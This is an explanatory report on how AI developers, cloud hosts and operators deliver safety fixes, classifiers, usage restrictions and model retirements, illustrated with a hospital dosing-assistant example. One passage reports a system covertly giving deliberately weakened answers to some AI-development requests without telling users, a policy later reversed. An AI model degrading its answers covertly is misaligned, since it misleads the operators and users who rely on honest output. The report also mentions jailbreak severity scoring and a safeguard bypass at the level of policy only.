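# How AI developers deliver safety updates and usage restrictions to the operators of deployed systems

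## What has to reach an AI operator, and by which routes?

A safety update for a deployed AI system is a change the developer makes after release to remove or reduce a risk of serious harm. A usage restriction is a limit on who may use the system, for what, or where. Developers need both because they cannot find every fault beforehand. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) expect testing before release to miss some dangers, and add that people keep finding ways to make a released model more capable, for instance by connecting it to other software tools. An update protects people only once it takes effect where they use the system, and the organisation in charge there is often not the developer.

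Suppose a company that sells software to hospitals adds an assistant to answer doctors' and nurses' questions about medicines. The assistant passes each question to an AI company's language model, which runs in a cloud provider's data centre. Some months after the launch, the AI company finds that the model sometimes recommends adult doses for small children.

### The parties

The AI company is the *developer*. The cloud provider is the *host*, which serves the model to paying customers and may not have helped build it, though some developers host their own models. The hospital software company is the *operator*, because it builds a product on the model and holds the account that the questions pass through. The doctors and nurses are the *end users*. The hospital, which bought the product, is between them and the operator.

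*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes a customer-service chatbot with much the same division of labour, and adds that the parties do not necessarily see or control what the others' components do, let alone the whole chain. The parties also know different things. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) looked at firms that adapt other companies' models, with healthcare as one of their examples. They argue that the original developers are unlikely to have expertise in every sector, while the adapting firms may lack the information about the underlying model that they would need to find its risks. For example, a pharmacist at the hospital software company would recognise a wrong dose at once but could not retrain the model, and the developer who could retrain it might not know that anyone was asking it about children's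 medicines.

### What may have to travel

The developer can respond to the dosing fault in several ways. It can retrain the model and issue new *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model answers. It can add a *safety classifier*, a separate model that screens questions or answers and blocks the harmful ones. It can add a line to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, or write a routing rule that sends questions about children's doses to a different model. If the fault lies in the client software, the code library that operators install to call the model, the developer can correct that library. It can also leave the software unchanged and advise operators to have a pharmacist check every dose, or forbid dosing advice in its usage policy.

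*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the technical changes into layers. Changes to the model layer include introducing new weights and storing the old ones at lower numerical precision to save computing power. The system layer includes classifiers, system prompts, routing rules and the tools a model may use. The surface layer is where people interact with the model, such as a chatbot or an API (the interface through which an operator's program calls the model).

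A fix in one layer may not help an operator who depends on another. Anthropic offers its Claude models both in its own apps and through an API. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to the system prompt of the Claude web and mobile apps do not apply to the API. If a developer fixed the dosing fault only by adding a line to its chatbot's prompt, a journalist who tested the chatbot would find it safe, but the hospital assistant would still give adult doses to toddlers. System-layer changes are also hard to see from outside, since the weights and the model's name can stay the same. Abraham and Bucknall call it a silent update when a developer changes behaviour in this way without public disclosure.

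An operator cannot simply swap in corrected weights if it has trained an adapter, a small add-on that specialises the model for its field, as a hospital software company might. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that an adapter needs the exact base model it was trained on, and that its behaviour on any other version is undefined. The operator's prompts also rest on unwritten assumptions about the form of the model's answers, which may not hold for the new weights.

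O'Brien and colleagues list restrictions on particular users, on the number of requests, on the model's capabilities and on its uses, with complete shutdown as the last resort. The more a developer knows about the people behind an account, the more narrowly it can target a restriction. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record a change of October 20, 2026 that lets an operator tell Anthropic which end customer each request is for, so that Anthropic can restrict one customer without restricting the operator's others. In the example, Anthropic could restrict a hospital that misused the assistant while the other hospitals kept using it.

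Usage policies apply to more people than the account holder. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also covers the end users of products that integrate Claude, and sets additional requirements for high-risk uses. Among nine developers, Abraham and Bucknall found none that tied its content policy to a particular model version, so an operator who stays on an older model is still subject to later policy changes.

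### The routes, and who has the last word

When a developer runs a model on its own servers, it can change the classifier or the prompt itself, and the change applies to the operator's later requests whether or not the operator knows about it. O'Brien and colleagues base their whole set of corrections on this control over access.

A developer has less of that control when another company hosts its model. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers several developers' models through Amazon Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that AWS owns and runs, and the developer has no access to those accounts. A corrected model therefore has to go through AWS before a Bedrock customer can use it. The cloud provider doesn't always run the models offered on its cloud, however. Google runs the offering described in Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google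 Cloud (Google managed)*, while Anthropic runs an "Anthropic managed" one that it launched on the same cloud in October 2026. An operator has to know which of the two it bought to know who can repair it.

Hosts can keep serving a model after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Bedrock listed it until September 10, 143 days later. Bedrock also kept a model from the Canadian developer Cohere for about eleven months after Cohere withdrew it. Neither retirement is recorded as a safety measure, but a developer that retired a model because of its dosing advice would face the same delay. Hosts can also add protection. Microsoft's Azure cloud filters content by default for OpenAI's models, while OpenAI's own API does not.

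Operators control the software on their own machines, including client software that can carry safety functions. Anthropic's release notes for October 7, 2026 describe library versions that let a model control a web browser and that enforce, on the operator's side, the operator's own rules about which addresses and files the model can access. If such code has a flaw, Anthropic can publish a fixed version, but the operator has to install it. Operators have even more control over an open-weight model, whose parameters they can download and run without the developer. O'Brien and colleagues call restrictions on such models "largely unenforceable."

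Notices and contracts do not deliver software. A notice works only if its reader acts on it. A contract can oblige an operator to follow a restriction, and whoever controls access can enforce it fastest by cutting that access off. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes how AWS combines the two. AWS emails the account holder with questions about suspected violations, and reserves the right to suspend access to a model or to all of Bedrock.

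### What "automatic" covers

An update is automatic if it takes effect without a decision by the operator at the time, even if the operator can opt out. Arrangements that fit this definition can have very different consequences for the nurse.

Developers force some changes on operators. On October 7, 2026, Anthropic restricted a tool that agents on its servers use to fetch web pages, to reduce the risk that an agent leaks data. The tool now opens only addresses that have already appeared in certain parts of the session, such as a user's message or a search result. Anthropic told operators they could work around this by sending the address in a user's message, but it listed no setting that restores the old behaviour.

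For whole model versions, hosts often leave operators some choice. Microsoft's *Model versions* sets out three settings for standard deployments on Azure.

| Setting | When a newer version becomes the default | When the old version retires |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade at the new default | Moves to the new version | Moves to the current default |
| Upgrade when the version expires | Stays on the old version | Moves to the next available version |
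| Opt out | Stays on the old version | Stops working until the operator selects a supported version |

An operator who opts out of automatic upgrades, or who chooses to upgrade at expiry, can stay on the old version until it retires, but no setting keeps it running after that. In a case like the dosing fault, upgrading at expiry deserves the most suspicion, because it is called automatic but could leave the hospital on the flawed version until Microsoft retires it. If the operator opts out and does nothing, the system stops working when the version retires. Whether that outage is safer than the old model depends on whether the ward has another source for doses.

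Even on the quickest update setting, Microsoft gives Azure customers at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default, and operators use that time to test. Microsoft also keeps the previous major version available until it retires, so customers can switch back. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that operators can roll back their own prompts and filters but not the provider's model. This is true where a provider replaces a model outright, but it is too strong for Azure, at least until the retirement date.

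At the other end, an operator-initiated update takes effect only after the operator decides to install or adopt it. The clearest example is a new client library. Another, for operators who fix the model version in their code, is manually switching from a named version to its successor.

### From discovery to protection

Between the day the developer discovers the dosing fault and the day the assistant stops repeating it lie six steps:

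1. The developer makes a fix.
2. The developer releases it to its own servers, to hosts or for download.
3. The operator learns of the fix.
4. The operator decides whether to adopt it, perhaps after testing.
5. The developer, the host or the operator installs it.
6. The fix works: the dangerous answers stop, and nothing else that matters breaks.

Exposure time is the period in which an operator runs a flawed system although a fix exists. It lasts from the end of step 1 to step 6. A forced change on the developer's servers skips steps 3 and 4, but the other steps still take time, as a fault at Anthropic in 2025 showed. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers on August 5 and came back with worse answers. Users complained within days, but their complaints looked like the usual ones, and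 Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August. It began deploying a fix on September 4 and finished the rollout on its own platform and Google Cloud by September 16, and on Bedrock by September 18. Full coverage therefore took twelve to fourteen days from first deployment, even though no operator had to decide anything. The fault lowered the quality of answers and was not a safety emergency, so Anthropic might well move faster over a dangerous dose.

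Anthropic marked the incident as resolved on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), on September 17, a day before the date it later gave for Bedrock. A Bedrock customer that relied on the status page may have considered itself safe slightly too early.

Step 6 is easy to take for granted. In the same weeks, Anthropic rewrote part of the code that picks each next word to fix a known error, and removed a workaround it thought it no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug, which then sometimes produced completely wrong results. Anthropic's tests had not caught the decline that users were reporting. Cesarano and Monperrus regard this kind of unnoticed failure as typical of AI systems, where a tightened filter can block valid answers while the monitoring screens show normal speed and few errors. A new dosing classifier that also blocked correct advice on treating an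 overdose would seem to the operator's engineers to be working normally.

### Stale and ignored information

An operator may still be running the flawed assistant a month after the release for either of two reasons. If the warning never arrived, the operator is acting on *stale* information, and the chain broke at or before step 3. If the warning arrived and the operator did nothing, the information was *ignored*, and the chain broke at step 4. The developer can't distinguish these cases from its usage records, which show only that the operator still calls the old version. Better contact lists help with stale information, but not when the operator has received the warning and ignored it.

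*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why users of an AI system may not know its risks: suppliers withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons; a supplier may not know that it has created a risk; or the risk arises only when several suppliers' components are combined. The wrong doses, for example, might result from combining the developer's model with the operator's medicines database, in which case neither company would find the fault by testing its own part.

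A warning can reach an operator without reaching the employee who could judge its importance. AWS sends its compliance questions to the email address on the account and tells customers to keep that address current and monitored. Microsoft announces retirements by email to a subscription's owners and contributors, through service alerts and in tables in its documentation. At a hospital software company, those recipients are probably cloud engineers and may not include the person answerable for clinical safety. O'Brien and colleagues describe an invented scenario in which a developer cuts the number of requests customers can make per hour. The developer alerts all customers by email and in the API portal, and also contacts safety-critical customers about switching to other systems. It exempts safety-critical customers it approved in advance from the cut. That exemption makes sense for a cap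 on volume, but it would be wrong for the correction of a dosing fault, because hospitals are the customers who most need it.

Some operators know they need to update and are willing to, but can't. A customer who signed as Daniel asked on Microsoft's question forum what to update to, because the transcription model behind the customer's service had a listed retirement date of October 15, 2025, and the settings page offered nothing newer. One post can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that operators may run an old version for reasons other than carelessness.

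Automatic delivery lets a developer update software without a decision by the operator, but the operator still has to act on advice. If the developer replaces the model overnight, the operator's manual, training slides and assurances to hospitals may still describe the old one. If the remedy is a warning to check every child's dose by hand, someone on the ward has to read it.

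## How does a developer fix or restrict a model that it hosts itself?

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it without waiting for operators, but must still decide how much to take away from them. O'Brien and colleagues sort the options, which they call deployment corrections, into five groups. The table lists the groups roughly from mildest to most severe, with an example of how each could affect the hospital assistant.

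| Correction | Examples | Possible effect on the hospital assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block certain accounts, or serve only approved ones | Works normally if the operator has approval, otherwise stops |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the requests per hour, or the number of end users | Nurses get no answer at busy times |
| Limits on features | Filter answers, or shorten the text the model can take in | Long patient records no longer fit |
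| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from other software | The operator has to close the assistant, or it can no longer search the medicines database |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power, or delete it | The assistant stops |

The order is only a rough guide. Serving only approved accounts is a limit on users, but it shuts out every customer not on the list. A filter on answers applies to everyone, yet most operators may never notice it. Developers can also combine measures, for example by letting outside auditors train the model further while removing that option for everyone else.

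Some measures need information that the developer may not have. To ban a high-stakes use, it has to know what its customers do with the model. O'Brien and colleagues call for identity checks on customers for this reason, but add that the people who use an operator's product may be harder to identify than the operator who pays for the model. Retraining a model on human feedback is less effective than it appears, because it can steer the model away from dangerous answers but leaves the underlying ability in place, and someone may still find a way to draw it out.

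Shutting a model down is the surest measure, but also the most likely to hurt operators. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries it could lead to deaths. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but few other products depended on either one at the time. A company may hesitate much longer to shut down a model that hospitals use every day, especially if its competitors keep theirs running.

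All of this depends on the developer controlling access to the model. The developer loses that control if it publishes the weights or a thief copies them. If a partner company holds the weights, O'Brien and colleagues say the developer should require the partner to carry out the developer's corrections.

### Deciding before the emergency

O'Brien and colleagues borrow a four-stage process from cybersecurity. In the first stage, preparation, the developer lists the threats it expects, decides what evidence would trigger a correction, and writes down who may order one. The developer and any customers whose work is critical to safety also agree on a fallback, which can be an older model, ordinary software or a person.

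Staff and automated checks monitor the model's inputs and outputs, user reports and the news for problems. Someone has to sort real incidents from false alarms, because staff who see too many false alarms start to dismiss real ones.

Execution has two parts, containment and remedy. For the dosing fault, the developer might contain the danger in an afternoon by blocking questions about children's doses, then spend weeks retraining the model. In the follow-up stage, it tests the repair, ideally with outside experts, decides whether to restore the full service, and works out why it missed the fault.

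*Deployment corrections* uses an invented scenario to show why the decisions have to be made in advance. Between one and two in the morning, a model begins to give answers unrelated to the questions. Once more than 3% of responses draw complaints, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a small group of essential customers, who continue to receive wrong answers. By five o'clock the security team has concluded that someone has hacked the service. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader follows the written plan and shuts the model down.

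The framework was a proposal in 2023, and Anthropic has since built parts of it. When it launched its Mythos-class models in June 2026, Anthropic began to keep all traffic to them for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' clouds, so that its staff could find attacks spread over many requests. Later that month, in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company announced a team to watch around the clock for reports of serious jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. It also began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four points:

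- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of harmful task it opens up;
- how little effort an attack would need;
- how easily other people could obtain the technique.

For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but it sets no deadline for finishing. The scale rates only deliberate attempts to defeat safeguards, so it would not cover a model that recommends adult doses for toddlers in reply to honest questions.

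### How a new classifier goes live

A developer can replace a safety classifier without changing the model's weights, which makes the classifier well suited to urgent fixes. The main danger is that the new classifier blocks harmless requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000. Out of 10,000 requests, it would catch at most one dangerous request and block about ten harmless ones. A retrained classifier may also block requests that the old version allowed.

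Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, describe how the technology company Cisco manages these risks. Cisco runs protective filters for companies that use language models, and the paper is its own account of its system, without measured results. Developers such as Anthropic may work differently, but the procedure shows what a careful release involves:

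1. Engineers build the new version beside the old one. Released versions are *immutable*, meaning that nobody edits them afterwards.
2. They run the new version on a large store of prompts, and staff examine where its decisions differ from the old version's.
3. They put it into live service in *shadow mode*. It judges requests, but the old version still decides what to block.
4. They compare the two on false alarms, on attacks caught and on the share of all requests flagged. Where they can't use customers' real prompts, they use synthetic or previously captured ones.
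5. They move customers to the new version gradually.
6. If something goes wrong, they can send customers back to the old version, which has stayed available and unchanged.

For classifiers and the logic that combines them, this takes "several days to weeks." Cisco can respond faster to urgent threats with a signature, which is a rule that matches wording typical of a known attack. Engineers can predict the effect of a rule much better than that of a retrained classifier. They run the signature against the stored prompts, test it with the full set of filters and then extend it gradually to customers. Swanda and colleagues call this process swift but don't say how long it takes. An attacker may get past a signature by rewording the attack, so Cisco uses signatures as a stopgap while it retrains the classifier. A developer could handle the dosing fault the same way, first using a crude rule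 to block any question that mentions a child and a dose, then adding a trained classifier some weeks later.

Part of the delay comes before anyone writes a rule. Cisco gathers reports of new attacks every night and scores each one to decide which its analysts should look at:

P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3

T is the average priority of the attack techniques and models involved, and M is the priority of the models alone. S is the credibility of the source. E combines how easy the attack is to carry out with how readily Cisco could detect it or train against it. The result runs from 0 to 5, and Cisco archives reports that score too low. An attack described in an unreviewed preprint gets a lower S than the same attack from a more trusted source, so Cisco can be slower to address a genuine threat.

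Anthropic also chooses the threshold at which its classifiers block a request. It sets the threshold so that they block some requests that are probably harmless, which means a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier still reaches only harmless material. Anthropic made this *safety margin* much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

### Claude Fable 5 and its hidden limits

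Anthropic released Fable 5 publicly on June 9, 2026. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or one that looked like an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and Anthropic told the user. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the rate varied widely between customers. The biology safeguard was so broad that most biology and chemistry requests went to the older model, so a hospital's medicines assistant could have triggered it many times a day.

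Through another safeguard, Anthropic deliberately weakened some of Claude Fable 5's answers without telling users. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the safeguard applied to requests for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Anthropic had disclosed it in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document in which the company reports safety information, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

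Researchers and developers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model in such an underhand way. The objection matters even for operators that accept the restriction. An operator that receives a refusal can complain or try another model, but one that receives a deliberately poor answer may spend days looking for the fault in its own code, or build on the answer without noticing the problem.

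Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy within about two days. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it explained that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it needs time to make one robust. An invisible safeguard can be narrower, which let the company launch quickly with few false alarms. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and said that it would openly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and give API users a reason for the refusal. It also told Goldman that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

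Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Its guide for operators, *Refusals and fallback*, lists help with developing competing AI models as one reason for a refusal and states that harmless machine-learning work can trigger such a refusal. Willison welcomed the openness but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category.

### The suspension

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

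The government's order restricted only one group of users, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, while its other models kept running.

Operators could not easily have supplied that information. The hospital software company's account would not show the nationality of the nurse who types a question, and the company probably never asked. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised both developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Such controls might allow a narrower suspension next time, but hospitals would have to collect and pass on personal data they have no other reason to share.

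Anthropic complied under protest. It wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern, that the technique was narrow, and that other public models could do what the report described. It argued that the same standard would keep nearly every new model off the market, an argument in which it had a commercial interest. It also said that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

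### The return, and what it cost

While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier in consultation with the government. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platform and apps the next day. All customers had lost the model at the same time, but those who bought it through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft's Foundry waited longer to get it back. Anthropic promised to restore it there "as quickly as possible" without naming a date, and access returned soon afterwards.

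Fable 5 was unavailable for nineteen days, which falls within Cisco's range of days to weeks. That period included negotiation as well as engineering, so it is an upper limit on the time Anthropic needed to build and test the classifier. Because the model was off, nobody used it with the old safeguards during that time. A shutdown can therefore eliminate exposure while the developer works on a fix, but it causes an outage for everyone. Fable 5 returned with the new classifier in place, and operators had nothing to install.

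Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few remaining answers are not detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic's figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one. Anthropic also says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

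Anthropic admits that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Whether that was a worthwhile tradeoff depends on how dangerous the technique was. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report. If those tests are right, the new classifier removed little danger, and programmers put up with extra interruptions mainly so that the service could return. The government presumably saw a greater risk when it issued the order, but its letter to Anthropic did not explain it. The episode is good evidence that a developer can deliver a new safeguard to all its customers within weeks, but much weaker evidence that this safeguard made them safer.

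### What the operator's program receives

Anthropic's own apps make the switch to an older model automatically, but operators using the API have to set it up themselves. When a classifier blocks a request, the API returns a successful response marked as a refusal, often with no text. A program that checks only for errors would treat this as a success and might show the nurse a blank screen.

At the launch in June, operators could have the API pass blocked requests on automatically, but only from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, and only on Anthropic's own API and its platform on AWS, according to Anthropic's billing guide. According to Anthropic, an operator can now either let Anthropic choose the substitute for each kind of refusal or name up to three models itself. If Anthropic chooses, its recommendations can change without any work by the operator. The hospital software company would probably do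 better to name a model it has already tested on children's doses, and to repeat those tests when it changes the list.

The substitute model is used only when a classifier declines a request. If the first model is overloaded or its server fails, the operator gets the error. If the substitute is overloaded, the operator gets the original refusal. The feature therefore does not protect against a suspension like the one in June, when the chosen model was unavailable. For that, a hospital needs the kind of fallback that O'Brien and colleagues had in mind, which is agreed in advance and works without the model.

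Operators may also have to pay for refusals. Anthropic charges for blocked requests in some categories, including biology, even if the model produced no output. It does so to discourage people from testing its safeguards at scale, and says it chose categories in which it measures few false alarms. An operator in the life sciences still pays if the classifier blocks a legitimate question.

### Different safeguards for different customers

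Developers can avoid some of these false alarms by giving trusted customers fewer restrictions. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everyone with all its safeguards. It offered Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards, to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. It also planned a programme for selected biology researchers that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. Because these tiers differ in their classifiers and not in their weights, Anthropic can move a customer between them without building a new model.

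Tiers also affect who gets a model back first after a suspension. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on June 26, four days before it lifted the controls altogether. The version with fewer safeguards came back before the public one, probably because the government and Anthropic knew who would be using it. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue for keeping a list of approved customers, so that the developer can keep serving them when it has to cut off everyone else.

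Anthropic kept the division when it updated both models on September 1, 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 was open to everyone, that Mythos 5.1 was open only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, and that Anthropic had adjusted its safety interventions. According to Anthropic's migration guide, Fable 5.1's classifiers cover the same categories as before.

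Tiers like these suit large organisations with a security team and a contact at the developer. A small firm that tests hospital networks for weaknesses may have just as good a reason to ask a model about attacks, but until it passes the vetting, it has to use the public version and deal with its false alarms.

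## What happens when an operator stays on a fixed model version?

A developer can put a new classifier in front of a hosted model without asking anyone, but retrained weights usually come under a new version name, and the operator's program has to specify which model to use by name. The name in the program determines whether the hospital assistant moves to the retrained model or stays on the one that recommends adult doses for toddlers.

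### What the name in a request does

Some model names are *aliases*, which the provider can point to a newer version. Others are *snapshots*, each of which identifies one fixed version. OpenAI's gpt-4o is an alias, for example, and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 is a snapshot. If the hospital assistant uses the alias, a question takes three steps:

1. The operator's program sends the nurse's question with the name gpt-4o.
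2. The provider looks up which snapshot the alias stands for that day.
3. The provider runs that snapshot and returns its answer.

If the provider points the alias to a corrected snapshot on Tuesday, the hospital software company's assistant starts using it that day without any change to the company's code. If a request names a specific snapshot instead of the alias, the provider runs that same version every time. This is called *pinning*, and it normally lasts until the operator changes the name in the request or the provider retires the snapshot.

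Operators can't always tell from a model's name whether it refers to a fixed version or is an alias whose version can change. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic's snapshot names have carried no date, though each still refers to one fixed version. All nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer versioned names, but only two publish a list of which snapshot each alias currently stands for. Some aliases are designed to be updated. Google Cloud's auto-updated Gemini aliases always point to the latest stable model, according to its documentation. In its *Changelog*, OpenAI reports updating chat-latest on November 24, 2026, promises further regular updates, and recommends other models for production use.

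The model behind an alias can change many times. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered the name deepseek-chat since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases behind it in nineteen months. With the move to version 2.5, DeepSeek put the same model behind a second name, deepseek-coder, and kept both names so that older programs would keep working. According to TrueFoundry, a company that sells software for managing AI models, DeepSeek's documentation later listed July 24, 2026 as the deprecation date for deepseek-chat and mapped the name to its V4 Flash model. DeepSeek published release notes, but an operator that never read them would have received every fix and every new fault in those releases without knowing it.

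An operator that requests a model by its exact name can still get a different model. From November 6, 2026, Google sends requests for a preview version of one of its embedding models (which turn text into numbers for searching) to the finished version, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's notices. Abraham and Bucknall found a similar policy for old versions of Meta's Llama at Groq, a company that hosts other developers' models.

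### What pinning freezes

Pinning a model version normally keeps its weights fixed. Microsoft promises fixed weights and a fixed API for finished models on Azure, and says its security patches to the serving software don't affect the models' answers. It doesn't make that promise for preview models.

The provider can still change the classifiers, the system prompt, the routing rules or the amount of computing it spends on each answer. Fable 5 kept its name when it returned in July 2026 with a new classifier, so operators who had pinned that version got the classifier too. Hosts can also run the same model version in different ways, and storing the weights at lower precision can change the model's answers. Together AI and Groq both serve OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Together AI discloses that it stores the weights in a compact four-bit format, while Groq does not disclose its format.

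If the developer fixes the dosing fault by blocking dangerous answers with a classifier on its own servers, the hospital is protected along with every other operator, even though it has pinned its model version. But if the developer retrains the model instead, the hospital doesn't get the fix until it switches to the new version.

### The case for pinning

A hospital software company may have spent weeks checking its prompts against a list of dosing questions, but the results apply only to the model it tested. If an alias moves to a new version overnight, the company is running a model it has never checked, which may do worse on those questions. Pinning also helps after an accident. An investigator who wants to know why the assistant recommended a certain dose in March can put the same question to the same version, provided the operator recorded its name and the provider still serves it.

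*Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025) classifies leaving a model version unpinned as a code smell, a programming habit that doesn't cause a failure by itself but makes software less reliable or harder to maintain. The researchers built a tool that searches programs for five such habits and ran it on 200 open-source Python systems. It found unpinned models in 72 (36%). They checked a sample of 23 of these alerts by hand, and 22 were correct. They did not estimate how many cases the tool missed, so the true share could be higher.

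The study counts how often developers don't pin a version, but it doesn't measure whether unpinned programs fail more often. Open-source projects may also differ from software that a company sells to hospitals. Besides pinning, the study advises operators to record the version they use and change it through a controlled process, which means somebody has to look at new versions regularly.

### The case against

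An operator that stays on a fixed model version also does not get the safety training that developers add to later versions, and any fault in the old weights remains. OpenAI and Anthropic both introduce their retirement rules by saying that they retire older models as they launch "safer and more capable" ones. The companies are describing their own products, though, and a newer model can be worse at a particular task.

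The longer an operator waits to upgrade, the more work upgrading can take. Mahmoudi and colleagues advise operators to explicitly set the *temperature*, which controls how random the answers are. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, models from Claude 4.7 onwards return an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but the default. An operator that followed the advice on an older Claude model may have to rewrite its requests before upgrading.

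Model retirements cause more problems for operators that have trained their own version of a model. OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned model together with its base model. It plans to retire GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, but from January 6 even active customers can no longer start new training jobs on its self-serve platform. A hospital software company with its own version of GPT-4.1 would have to train a successor before January 6 or go without one. Microsoft, by contrast, set October 14, 2026 as the retirement date for the base GPT-4.1 on Azure but lets customers run their fine-tuned versions until October 14, 2027. Any dosing fault that such a version inherited could remain in use for a year after the base model is retired.

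### How long a provider keeps an old version

An operator can't stay on a snapshot forever. Providers first *deprecate* a model (announce its end while it still works) and then retire it. The table lists the companies' published rules for finished models.

| Provider | Notice or minimum life | On the last day |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months' notice; 3 months for specialised variants and image models | The standard API refuses requests |
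| Anthropic | At least 60 days' notice | Requests fail |
| Google Cloud | A retirement date listed for each model | Requests typically fail |
| Microsoft Azure | Usually 18 months of service from launch; at least 60 days' notice | Standard deployments move to a newer version unless the operator has opted out; others fail |
| Amazon Bedrock, models launched before September 7, 2026 | At least 12 months of service; at least 6 months' notice | Requests fail |
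| Amazon Bedrock, models launched since then | 6 months' or 45 days' notice, depending on the model | Requests fail |

Developers can withdraw preview models much faster. OpenAI may give as little as two weeks' notice for them. Microsoft gives at least 30 days' notice and then upgrades or ends every preview deployment, so operators cannot stay on the old version.

Operators do not always get the minimum notice period. OpenAI gave exactly three months' notice that it would retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on October 14, 2026, although both appear to be generally available models, which should have had six. Anthropic has kept to its minimum, but its notice has become shorter. It gave about six months for the Claude 2 models in January 2025, and between 60 and 62 days for every retirement it has announced since December 2025. Google Cloud, by contrast, postponed the retirement of one image model from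 October 2, 2026 to March 15, 2027, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

Operators on Bedrock may face a higher price or lose access to a model before its last day. Under the older rules in AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, the developer can raise the price after the first three months of the notice period. Under both sets of rules, customers may lose access to a model in its notice period if they haven't used it for 15 days. A hospital that keeps an older model in reserve for emergencies could lose access this way, because the model may sit idle for months.

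### One model, several last days

Hosts set many of these dates themselves, so how long an operator can keep a pinned snapshot can depend on where it bought access. The Azure dates in this table come from Microsoft's June 2026 schedule.

| Model | Developer's own API | Another host |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | April 20, 2026 | Bedrock: September 10 to November 27, 2026, depending on the region |
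| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2026 | Bedrock: January 8, 2027 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 30, 2026 | Bedrock: April 8, 2027 |
| Cohere command-r-03-2024 | September 15, 2025 | Bedrock: August 19, 2026 |
| GPT-5 | December 11, 2026 | Azure: February 6, 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 | January 14, 2027 | Azure: October 14, 2026 |

The September 10 date that Abraham and Bucknall give for Claude 3 Haiku applies to most Bedrock regions, but AWS set November 13 for data centres including those in Mumbai, Singapore and Zurich, and November 27 for central Canada. A Canadian hospital could therefore have used the model for seven months after Anthropic retired it. AWS's table shows a notice period of only 31 to 43 days for these later regions, although AWS promises six months on the same page.

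Cloud hosts sometimes retire a model before its developer does. Microsoft scheduled GPT-4.1 to leave Azure three months before OpenAI's own retirement date. An operator that follows only the developer's announcements may therefore switch models too late or too early. Anthropic tells customers on cloud platforms to check which dates apply to them and not to rely on an email.

### Retirement as a slow forced update

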